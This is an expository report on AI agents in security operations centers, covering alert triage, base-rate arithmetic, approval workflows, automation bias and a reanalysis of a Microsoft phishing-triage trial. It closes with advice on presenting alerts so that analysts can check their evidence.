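# Reversible and overridable AI security tools: alert presentation, confidence display and approval workflows

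## Security alerts, automated responses and the people who handle them

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts, who investigate and decide what to do, work mostly from alerts, which are notices from a monitoring tool that some recorded activity may be an attack. Software has helped sort alerts for years. Since about 2023, SOCs have added language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and then agents, AI systems that choose and run their own steps, such as searching logs or disabling an account. An agent can judge whether activity is malicious and then act on that judgment, so it matters whether its users can check its recommendations, overrule them and undo its actions.

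When an employee's laptop briefly connects to an unfamiliar internet address every minute, a monitoring tool may flag the connections as malware contacting an attacker's server and propose isolating the laptop, or cutting it off from the network. Isolation stops the attacker from sending instructions or copying files if the alert is right, but one person loses a few hours of work if it is wrong. The tool might also propose isolating a domain controller, the server that handles logins for a whole organization. That could lock thousands of people out, but an attacker who stays in control of the server could take over all of their accounts.

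### From log record to containment

The alert begins as a log entry. Security software on the laptop records which program opened the connection, and the firewall records the address and the time. Copies of both usually go to a central store called a security information and event management system (SIEM), where analysts can search them together. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 25 SOC practitioners, the security chief of one organization said it generates millions of logs a day.

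At the detection step, a rule or a statistical model picks the record out of that mass. A simple rule would raise an alert whenever a program contacts the same unknown address at fixed intervals. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organization. In the survey, 86% said that alerts from the software on laptops and servers trigger a response, and 78% said the same of automated SIEM alerts. Detection already used machine learning before language models arrived, mainly to spot unusual behavior and link related events. Language models have a smaller role. About half of the practitioners in the interview study could imagine one scanning logs for anomalies, but they doubted that it could handle the volume, and they wanted the process to be deterministic, so that the same record always produces the same result.

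The next step is triage, the first decision about whether to close the alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, describes a pipeline in which software filters and ranks alerts and groups related ones, then a language model helps the analyst with the rest. These tools most often lack local knowledge. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the organization's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The laptop's regular connections could have an equally ordinary explanation, such as a program checking for updates.

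Investigation is where AI agents have changed the work most. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe a fourteen-month study in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. To investigate an alert like the laptop's, an analyst there

1. looks up the external address in threat-intelligence services, to see whether anyone has linked it to attacks;
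2. searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it around the time of the alert;
3. checks which device held that internal address at that moment, since networks lend addresses out temporarily;
4. finds the person to whom the device belongs.

Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, and the lookups run in separate systems. The researchers found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and waiting for results, and a small fraction of the time judging the alert. So they built an agent that performs the lookups and drafts a report. All of its tools are read-only, and the analyst gives the verdict.

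Analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of the cases where they ran it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. Reuse shows that analysts found the output acceptable, but not that it was correct, and the time saving is based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. The agent cannot change anything itself, so Banstola and colleagues argue that a failed run results only in a wasted investigation, but a mistaken report can still persuade an analyst to close a real attack as harmless.

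Containment, the last step, is any action that limits a suspected attack, such as isolating the laptop, blocking the external address or disabling the employee's account. Some products now take this step autonomously. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes one that does so for threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts when its confidence is high.

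### Why most alerts can be wrong when the tool is usually right

A tool can make two kinds of error: false positives, where it classifies harmless activity as malicious, and false negatives, where it classifies an attack as harmless. The number of each that an analyst encounters depends on the tool's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are malicious. Because attacks are rare, the base rate often matters more.

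Suppose a tool examines 10,000 events, 1% of which are malicious. It catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The tool raises 293 alerts, and 95 of them, or 32%, are real. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of attacks that the tool detects and *f* for the share of harmless events that it flags, the general formula is

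share of alerts that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This tool classifies 98% of all events correctly, but two thirds of its alerts are false. A buyer who hears only the first figure will expect far fewer false alerts than the analyst sees. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of real alerts only to 34%, while halving the rate at which the tool flags harmless events, to 1%, would raise it to 49%. If only one event in a thousand were malicious, fewer than 5% of the alerts would be real. In a test on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 98% of the alerts would be real, so results from a balanced test set can mislead a SOC about how many alerts in its own queue will be real.

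By this calculation, the laptop alert has about a one in three chance of being a real attack before anyone investigates. The investigation is meant to refine that estimate. A bad reputation for the external address raises it, and finding that an update service is responsible for the connections lowers it to nearly zero.

### Four grants of authority

The consequences of a wrong verdict depend on what the organization lets the tool do with it. The four main options differ most clearly in what happens if nobody looks at the screen.

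| The tool | In the laptop case | If no analyst responds |
|---|---|---|
| informs | It shows the connections and the address's reputation | The laptop stays online |
| recommends | It also proposes isolation, which the analyst would carry out | The laptop stays online |
| acts after approval | It prepares the isolation and carries it out once an analyst accepts | The laptop stays online while the request waits |
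| acts and reports | It isolates the laptop and then notifies the analyst | The laptop is already offline |

A person decides both when a tool recommends an action and when it acts after approval, but a recommendation leaves more work to do before the decision takes effect. An analyst who has to open another console, find the laptop and isolate it by hand gets a few more chances to notice that the device is really a domain controller than an analyst who only has to click "approve". The point where a workflow stops for a person to approve or reject the action is called an approval gate.

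Scales like this one come from research on automation in general. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a single scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, on the grounds that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. It separates four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. On that scheme, the university's agent is highly automated in the first two functions but has no power to carry out actions, so no single level describes its autonomy. An organization can also vary a tool's authority by target, for example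 by letting it isolate laptops by itself but only recommend isolating a domain controller.

### How analysts use AI, and how widely

The most detailed record of what analysts ask a language model for comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' networks. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 3,090 queries that 45 of its analysts sent to GPT-4 from May 2023 to March 2024. In the largest group, 31% of queries, analysts pasted in a command from a log and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11% dealt with scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious?"

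Singh and colleagues interpret this as a preference among analysts for getting evidence and context from the model and making the decision themselves. That may well be right, but analysts may also have rarely asked for verdicts because they knew the model lacked much of the information it would need. It had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Analysts also received judgments they had not requested, because the model's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behavior and suggested next steps. The 4% counts only questions, so it is a poor measure of how much the answers influenced analysts. Use was also uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries, and the study did not measure whether the model's answers were accurate or improved decisions.

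By late 2026 AI was common in SOCs, though survey estimates vary widely, partly because the surveys ask about different things. In the survey that Crowley reports, 79% of respondents used some AI or machine-learning tool, but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow. The other 43% used it without one, often as individuals and with no agreed way to check the output. The figures for agents are lower. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covers an October survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, in which 25% of security teams were actively using agents, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering them within two years and 20% had no plans. The agents' tasks ranged from retrieving information to blocking internet addresses.

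Companies that sell AI for SOCs report higher adoption. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey by the vendor Prophet Security, found that 40% of 250 respondents were running AI in their SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey by another vendor, Dropzone AI, in which 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Yet Dropzone AI quotes the research firm Gartner's 2026 estimate that stand-alone SOC agents had reached only 1% to 5% of their market, compared with 20% to 50% for AI assistants built into existing security products. The gap between the vendors' results and Gartner's estimate probably comes from who answers vendors' surveys and what they count as autonomous. On Gartner's figures, a SOC in 2026 was much more likely to have an AI assistant than an agent with authority of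 its own.

Reluctance to let AI act without human approval extends beyond security. In IT operations generally, 77% of companies hesitate to allow it, according to *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Speed against two sources of error

One argument for automatic action is that many alerts are never read. According to Kelly, the Dropzone AI survey found that SOCs never investigated 55% of their alerts, and *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the share at nearly half in many organizations. In the worked case, if analysts left a random 55% of the 293 alerts unread, they would miss about 52 real attacks, about ten times as many as the 5 that the tool failed to detect. Good ranking would lower that number, but a SOC that requires a person to make every decision has to take those missed attacks into account.

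Practitioners disagree about how to weigh delay against mistakes. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated responses are too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since after a wrongly locked account "the admin can unlock it the next day." Either can be right, depending on the case. Compared with waiting for an analyst who always decides correctly, isolating machines at once prevents the harm a real attacker would do during the wait, but it disrupts every harmless machine that was flagged. With 95 real alerts and 198 false ones, immediate isolation is better only if the harm prevented in a real case is more than about twice the disruption in a mistaken one. An attacker copying files from a laptop could do that much harm within minutes. For the domain controller, both the harm and the disruption are enormous, and the ratio between them might be above or below two.

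Real analysts can reject a sound proposal, or accept a bad one because the tool made it, which is known as automation bias. SOC staff have traditionally complained about false positives, but as practitioners in the interview study delegate more to language models, they increasingly fear that a model will dismiss an attack and nobody will check. An approval step protects against only those tool errors that the approver can detect. An analyst who accepts all 293 proposals adds the delay but prevents none of the 198 mistaken isolations.

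## Do security analysts trust automated recommendations too much?

It is hard to say how often security analysts accept a tool's mistakes, because most research on automation bias comes from aviation and health care. Few experiments have used security tasks, and even fewer have tested working analysts. The most informative is a trial at Microsoft, in which analysts often accepted an AI agent's verdict that a real attack was harmless. Whether they also accept the agent's false alarms is less certain than the trial's published conclusion suggests.

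### Automation bias, complacency and the opposite error

Automation bias means relying on an automated judgment when the available evidence should have led the person to question it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a widely used definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition distinguishes two errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, for example when an analyst isolates a laptop that the tool flagged, even though the log shows that the laptop was only contacting an update service. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, for example when malware runs on a second laptop, the tool raises no alert, and the analyst never opens the log that would have revealed the malware.

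AI triage agents blur this distinction because they also issue verdicts on items they consider harmless. An analyst who closes a real attack because the agent labeled it "not malicious" has followed explicit advice, but has still missed the attack, just as if the tool had raised no alert. Asking which verdict was wrong is usually clearer for a SOC than asking which type of error the analyst made.

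Some mistakes don't count as automation bias because of the condition about available evidence. If an attacker has deleted the relevant logs and the tool therefore judges a laptop clean, an analyst who agrees is wrong but had no reason to doubt the tool. But if a tool proposes isolating a machine that the organization's inventory lists as a domain controller, an analyst who approves without checking the inventory shows automation bias, even if isolation turns out to be the right decision.

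Complacency is related, but concerns attention more than decisions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 proposal that people give less attention to channels that a machine already monitors. SOC analysts often face overload and fatigue, which make complacency worse, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*.

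People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An analyst who overrules a correct decision to isolate a compromised machine leaves the attacker connected. Appropriate reliance means accepting the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so training that only makes analysts more suspicious may replace one error with the other.

### Why an agreement rate cannot show over-trust

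The rate at which analysts accept a tool's recommendations is the easiest figure to collect, but it can't show alone whether they trust the tool too much. Suppose a tool judges 100 alerts and gets 90 right. One analyst accepts the 90 correct verdicts and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another rejects 10 correct verdicts and accepts the rest, including all 10 wrong ones. Both accept 90% of the verdicts, but the first analyst catches every error and the second catches none.

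With *q* for the share of verdicts that are right, *a* for the share of right verdicts that the analyst accepts and *w* for the share of wrong verdicts that the analyst accepts,

agreement rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

Over-trust is measured by how often analysts accept the tool's wrong verdicts, and the more accurate the tool, the less this affects their overall rate of agreement with it. If the tool is right 99% of the time, an analyst who accepts every error agrees with it only one percentage point more often than an analyst who catches every error, provided they treat the correct verdicts alike.

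Knowing *w* is still not enough to measure the tool's influence, because some people would have made the same mistake without it. That also requires a control group that judges the same cases unaided. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included such a group in an experiment with software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Compared with no software, correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%.

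Records from working SOCs rarely allow this comparison. For example, Banstola and colleagues report that analysts in the university SOC, who reused the agent's output more than 90% of the time, chose when to run it. The figure therefore leaves out cases in which they did not want its help. An experimenter can instead plant known errors in the tool's advice and count how many people follow them.

### The Microsoft trial

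This is what Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, did with an agent that triages suspicious emails reported by employees. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the text of the email and a list of its links. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

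- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the emails that the agent had judged malicious first. Each email came with the agent's verdict and a short explanation.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts or explanations, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

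The emails came from a set of 93 real reports, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that suited the new ones. For example, a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 received the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. Each queue contained one attack labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious. The other 23 verdicts, on four attacks and 19 harmless emails, were correct.

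Bono told the Aware group that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. These figures matched the queue, where 4 of 5 "malicious" verdicts and 19 of 20 "not malicious" verdicts were right. Pay gave the analysts a reason to be careful, but also to be fast. It ranged from $35 for an honest attempt to $85 for the top tenth in a ranking that multiplied speed by accuracy. Correctly identifying an attack earned four points, and correctly identifying a harmless email earned one. Bono removed 13 responses that scored below 40%.

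The table shows how many analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group never saw the agent's verdict, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% | +6 points |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | +6 points |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% | +21 points |
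| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% | +29 points |

The last row is the main evidence of over-trust. When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, 46% of the Aware analysts missed it, compared with 17% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 46 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The order of the emails may explain part of this result. In the Aware group's queue, the wrongly cleared attack always came after the five flagged emails, somewhere among 19 harmless ones. An analyst who has read a dozen harmless emails in a row may stop expecting an attack. The control group saw its attacks in random order. Comparing the Aware and Blind groups would separate the effect of the verdict from that of the order, but Bono's table of accuracy by verdict compares the Aware group only with the control group.

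The extra misses also may not all count as bias. The Aware analysts were less likely than the controls to call any kind of cleared email malicious, which made them worse on the one attack but better on the 19 harmless emails. Under the trial's scoring, they averaged about 18.5 points on the 20 cleared emails, and the controls averaged about 15.7. Accepting all 20 verdicts without opening an email would have earned 19 points, so by that scoring the Aware analysts trusted the agent slightly too little.

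This changes if a missed attack does more harm than four false alarms. Above a ratio of about 5 to 1, the Aware analysts do better than someone who accepts every verdict, and above about 14 to 1, the unaided controls do better than the Aware analysts. The realistic ratio depends on the email. A phishing message that leads to a stolen administrator account can do far more harm than 14 wasted investigations. But an employee had already found these emails suspicious enough to report, and if nobody else received the message, missing it may do very little harm.

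### Do analysts rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts?

Bono concludes that security analysts do not trust automated recommendations too much, partly because the share who wrongly called the planted harmless email malicious did not differ significantly between the Aware group (54%) and the controls (48%). In a literal sense the conclusion is right, because analysts who approved everything would have accepted all of the wrong verdicts, and these analysts rejected almost half.

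The stronger claim, that a wrong "malicious" verdict has no influence on analysts, needs more data than the trial collected. Each person saw one such email, so the comparison rests on 56 yes-or-no answers in one group and 52 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.54 × 0.46/56 + 0.48 × 0.52/52) ≈ 0.096,

which gives a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +25 points. The agent's false alarms might have made analysts somewhat more skeptical, or misled them almost as much as its false reassurances did. To narrow the interval to 10 points either side, the trial would have needed about 190 analysts in each group, or several planted false alarms per analyst.

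Bono also notes that the Aware group spent 53% longer than the controls on each malicious email, and takes this as a sign that analysts investigated what the agent had flagged. But nearly all of the Aware group's malicious emails were at the front of the queue, and people tend to be slow at the start of an unfamiliar task. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They spent an average of 71 seconds on the first three items and 48 seconds on the rest, a slowdown of almost the same size, though no agent was directing their attention. Here too, the Blind group's times would help decide between the two explanations.

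### Should a tool hide the emails it clears?

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges harmless, so analysts review only those it judges malicious. Bono argues that analysts mostly agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, so showing them these emails takes time and offers little protection. Bono calculates from the trial that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it, and attributes 83% of the gain to hiding the cleared emails. The 6.5 figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. With the planted error rate and a queue in which 20% of emails are malicious, the factor falls to 3.1.

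Bono's numbers allow an estimate of how much protection the hidden emails would offer. If 119 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, about the share in Microsoft's live sample, an agent with 80% recall (the share of attacks it flags) flags 95 of them and misses 24. At 80% precision (the share of its flags that are right), it also flags about 24 harmless emails. That leaves 881 cleared emails, 24 of which are attacks.

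If analysts read those 881 emails with the agent's verdicts in view and miss 46% of the attacks, as the Aware group did, they catch about 13. At 1.8 minutes per email, that takes about 26 hours. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the unit must be minutes. The per-email times add up to the table's total of about 50 for the whole 25-email queue, and 50 seconds is too short to investigate 25 emails.) The same method gives rough figures for four ways of handling the whole batch.

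| What analysts read | Attacks found, of 119 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| All emails, without an agent | 98 | 39 hours |
| Flagged emails only | 84 | 5 hours |
| All emails, with verdicts shown | 97 | 32 hours |
| All emails, with "not malicious" verdicts withheld | 104 | 40 hours |

Hiding the cleared emails saves 26 hours of reading, and a SOC that cannot spare that time may reasonably choose it. But reading them would catch 13 attacks, or one every two hours, which many SOCs would consider time well spent. Another option, suggested by the last row, is to show analysts the cleared emails without the verdicts. Based on the control group's figures, analysts would then catch about 20 of the 24 missed attacks but raise about 300 false alarms, compared with 120 if they saw the verdicts.

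These estimates are uncertain because the trial was small. The 13 could easily be 10 or 16, and analysts might catch fewer attacks here, where attacks make up less than 3% of the pile, than in the trial, where they made up 5%. The estimates depend even more on the agent's recall. At 98% recall, it would miss only two or three attacks, and reviewers would spend about 20 hours on each one they found. On Bono's 93 emails, the agent missed no attacks, so reading the cleared pile would have wasted the reviewers' time.

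So the case for hiding depends on how many attacks the agent misses in a particular organization's mail, and a SOC that never looks at the cleared emails has little way to find out. Someone who cannot see the verdict could estimate the number by reading a random sample of emails, which would take a small fraction of the 26 hours.

### Distrust of advice labeled "AI"

Other experiments seem to find the opposite of over-trust. van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports about software flaws from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report ended with a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often with the recommendations attributed to an AI. Those who knew more about security disagreed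 less, but knowledge of machine learning made no difference.

However, the students did not consider the AI more biased. Van Gerwen and colleagues used an equivalence test and found that any difference between the bias ratings for the two sources was small enough to fall within a margin set in advance. They call the experiment a "plausibility probe" and want it repeated with professionals before anyone generalizes from it.

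The Dutch and Microsoft results can both be true, because Van Gerwen and colleagues compared AI advice with human advice, whereas Bono compared AI advice with no advice. An analyst might give an AI's advice less weight than a colleague's and still be far more likely to miss an attack after reading it than with no advice. Disagreeing with a recommendation is also a mistake only if the recommendation was right. A preference for human advisers is therefore weak evidence that analysts will catch an AI's errors.

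The effect of the label does not seem very stable either. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, each cadet received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Cadets switched 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference well within chance. The adviser's reported level of testing mattered more. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when told testing was still under way.

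### How far expertise protects people

Kahn and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the cadets would resist wrong advice better than civilians. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. On the easier images, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the civilians did (44.4% and 45.1% of trials).

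The percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated the chance of following it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The figures for rejecting good advice are harder to interpret. The cadets' 44.4% is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number in which they saw any AI advice on an easy image. The count therefore seems to include people who appear to have rejected the correct advice only because their first answer already matched it and they had nothing to change. If so, the true rate of aversion could be much lower, and the finding that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice would lose most of its support.

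The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups differed in year, country and training, so the cause can't be determined. The experiment also tested only commission errors and gave nobody the chance to overlook an aircraft because a tool had failed to mention it.

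Research in other fields suggests that expertise reduces automation bias, but less than one might hope. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In all four without it, experts worked on a task from their own field. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the outcome, or experts on an unfamiliar task. This suggests that much of the measured bias arose because participants had little reason to try.

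But experts can show strong bias even in their own work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The Microsoft analysts were also professionals with money at stake, and they still missed many cleared attacks.

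Years on the job may also be a poor measure of expertise at a particular task. In the Microsoft trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks than the others. Bono attributes this to junior analysts spending more of their working day on reported phishing emails.

There is less to learn from *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025), a small study of master's students that the news site Help Net Security covered the same year. Two focus groups answered questions about phishing, passwords and responses to attacks. On the easy and medium tasks, the ten students who could use a language model did better than the eleven who could not. Results on the hard tasks were mixed. On one question about defenses, several students with access to the model chose the wrong strategy.

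Pekaric and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but they did not plant errors or test the model alone, so it is unclear whether the wrong answers came from the model or from the students. They also link good results with a language model to psychological resilience, measured by a questionnaire. But among the ten students who had the model, resilience scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30. A correlation based on such small differences among ten people could easily disappear in a larger sample.

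### The effort of checking

How much people trust automated suggestions may depend more on the work needed to check or correct them than on general attitudes to AI. Beck and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an AI had extracted the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and included several kinds of error. Half of the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right value.

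The group that had to type flagged fewer suggestions as wrong and accepted more of the incorrect ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as an example of how mental shortcuts lead to automation bias. It does not mention that the typing group was slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%) because it also rejected fewer correct suggestions. This difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the objection was justified.

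If SOC analysts can accept a verdict with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it, they will hold back some correct objections as well as some mistaken ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong verdict compared with rejecting a correct one. It probably isn't worthwhile when the wrong verdict marks a real attack as harmless.

The kind of error had a much larger effect than the typing. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. Anyone can check both kinds against the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Every participant saw suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors came from trusting the AI and how many from not knowing the rules. But the result fits the common-sense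 view that people correct what they can easily check.

The same idea could plausibly explain the lopsided results at Microsoft, because it is easier to check a claim that something is present than a claim that nothing is there. In one sample explanation that Bono reproduces, the agent labels an email malicious because it contains a fake DocuSign notice with a link to an unrelated domain. An analyst can check this by looking at the link. A sample explanation for a harmless email is that the analysis found no evidence of phishing, scams or malware. To verify that, the analyst has to repeat the full search, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary. This remains a hypothesis, because no security experiment has yet varied the effort of checking while keeping the verdict the same.

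Attitudes toward AI play some part. Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their views on AI at least a week before the task. Those with a more favorable view caught fewer errors, and the skeptics were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so some other trait might explain both the skepticism and the accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but it was only £0.75, so the result is weak evidence about professionals whose jobs depend on their judgment.

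### What analysts want, and what might help

*Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of responding to an attack. They preferred to do a task entirely by hand or automate it completely, and had little desire for anything in between. The survey measured preferences, so it cannot show whether analysts would make more or fewer mistakes under the arrangements they dislike. But it suggests a difficulty for tools that prepare an action and wait for approval, because these put analysts in the middle position that few respondents wanted. Analysts who would rather leave a task to the tool may review its proposed actions less carefully.

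*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024), an earlier review of 48 articles, recommends showing analysts a tool's reliability over time and its confidence in each recommendation. The Microsoft trial gave analysts accurate figures for reliability over time, and nearly half of them still missed the cleared attack. The trial had no comparison group that received no figures, so it can't show whether more analysts would have missed the attack without them. An accurate figure such as "95% correct" may also encourage analysts to stop checking, since the agent is probably right about any single email.

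Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains. Some evidence suggests that awareness helps. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, summarizes flight-simulator experiments in which participants did better after instructors explained automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. Making people responsible for their accuracy also reduced the bias.

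Two-person crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone, perhaps because both members were looking at the same display. If analysts behave similarly, a second approver who sees the same verdict and explanation will add less protection than people might expect.

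## Presenting an alert so that its evidence can be checked

To catch a tool's mistake, an analyst has to compare its report with something the tool did not write. How much work this takes depends on how the alert presents its evidence. Banstola and colleagues, who built the university SOC's AI agent, use "verifiability" to mean that an analyst can confirm a piece of information without redoing the work behind it.

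Suppose the tool reports that a reputation service has linked the laptop's unfamiliar external address to malware. Even if the report is accurate, the analyst has to look up the address again to confirm it, unless the alert includes a copy of the service's page that the analyst can check at a glance.

A verifiable claim can still be false. A tool might report that no other machine in the organization has contacted the address in an alert, and attach the search it ran. If the search covered only one office, an analyst who opens it can spot the error in seconds. But checking also has to be quick. If an investigation takes 15 minutes by hand, a draft that takes 3 minutes to read and 12 to confirm saves no time, and an analyst with a full queue may skip the confirmation.

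Language models produce readable text whether or not it is correct. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. They studied the last step of an investigation, in which an analyst summarizes the findings for auditors, lawyers and other stakeholders. Summaries that the models wrote on their own left out critical details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%. Between 42% and 77% had at least one of these faults, depending on how many had both. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort to write and were more readable and consistent, but these improvements don't guarantee accuracy.

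Omissions from a summary are harder to catch than errors. A reader can check a false sentence against the record, but will notice missing information only if they already know what the summary should include. Unlike links to sources, a fixed list of fields helps readers catch omissions, because an empty field is visible.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, treats the results as a reason to give models tools and a structured workflow. Tools would help when a model lacks access to a record, but Kramer and colleagues suspect the problem is weak security reasoning. Tools would help less with that, because a model may retrieve a critical detail and still leave it out if it doesn't recognize its importance.

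### The laptop alert, field by field

A poor version of the laptop alert might read:

> High severity: malware on laptop LT-2207. The device is communicating with an attacker's server. Isolate it immediately.

This is short and clear, but almost nothing in it except the laptop's name comes from a log. "Malware" and "an attacker's server" are guesses worded as observations. A better version, with details invented for illustration, would separate the guesses from the observations.

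| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observed | LT-2207 opened 60 connections to one external address between 09:00 and 10:00, about one a minute. A program named syncagent.exe opened them. |
| Source record | Firewall log and laptop security log for that hour, with links to the entries and to the searches that found them. |
| Inference | Malware may be contacting an attacker's server. The connections are regular, and no other machine has contacted the address in 30 days. |
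| Evidence against | The program has a valid signature from a software company. Two reputation services have no reports about the address. |
| Not checked | Whether the IT department installed the program (the software inventory did not respond). What the connections contained (they are encrypted). |
| Proposed action and effect | Isolate the laptop. One salesperson loses network access until an analyst releases it. The laptop is online now and stays online if nobody responds. |

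*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026) describes alert validation as gradually accumulating evidence, because an alert rarely contains enough for a confident decision. The second version shows the analyst how far that process has gone. The inference field could also hold a confidence figure and the tool's account of its reasoning, but both raise further problems.

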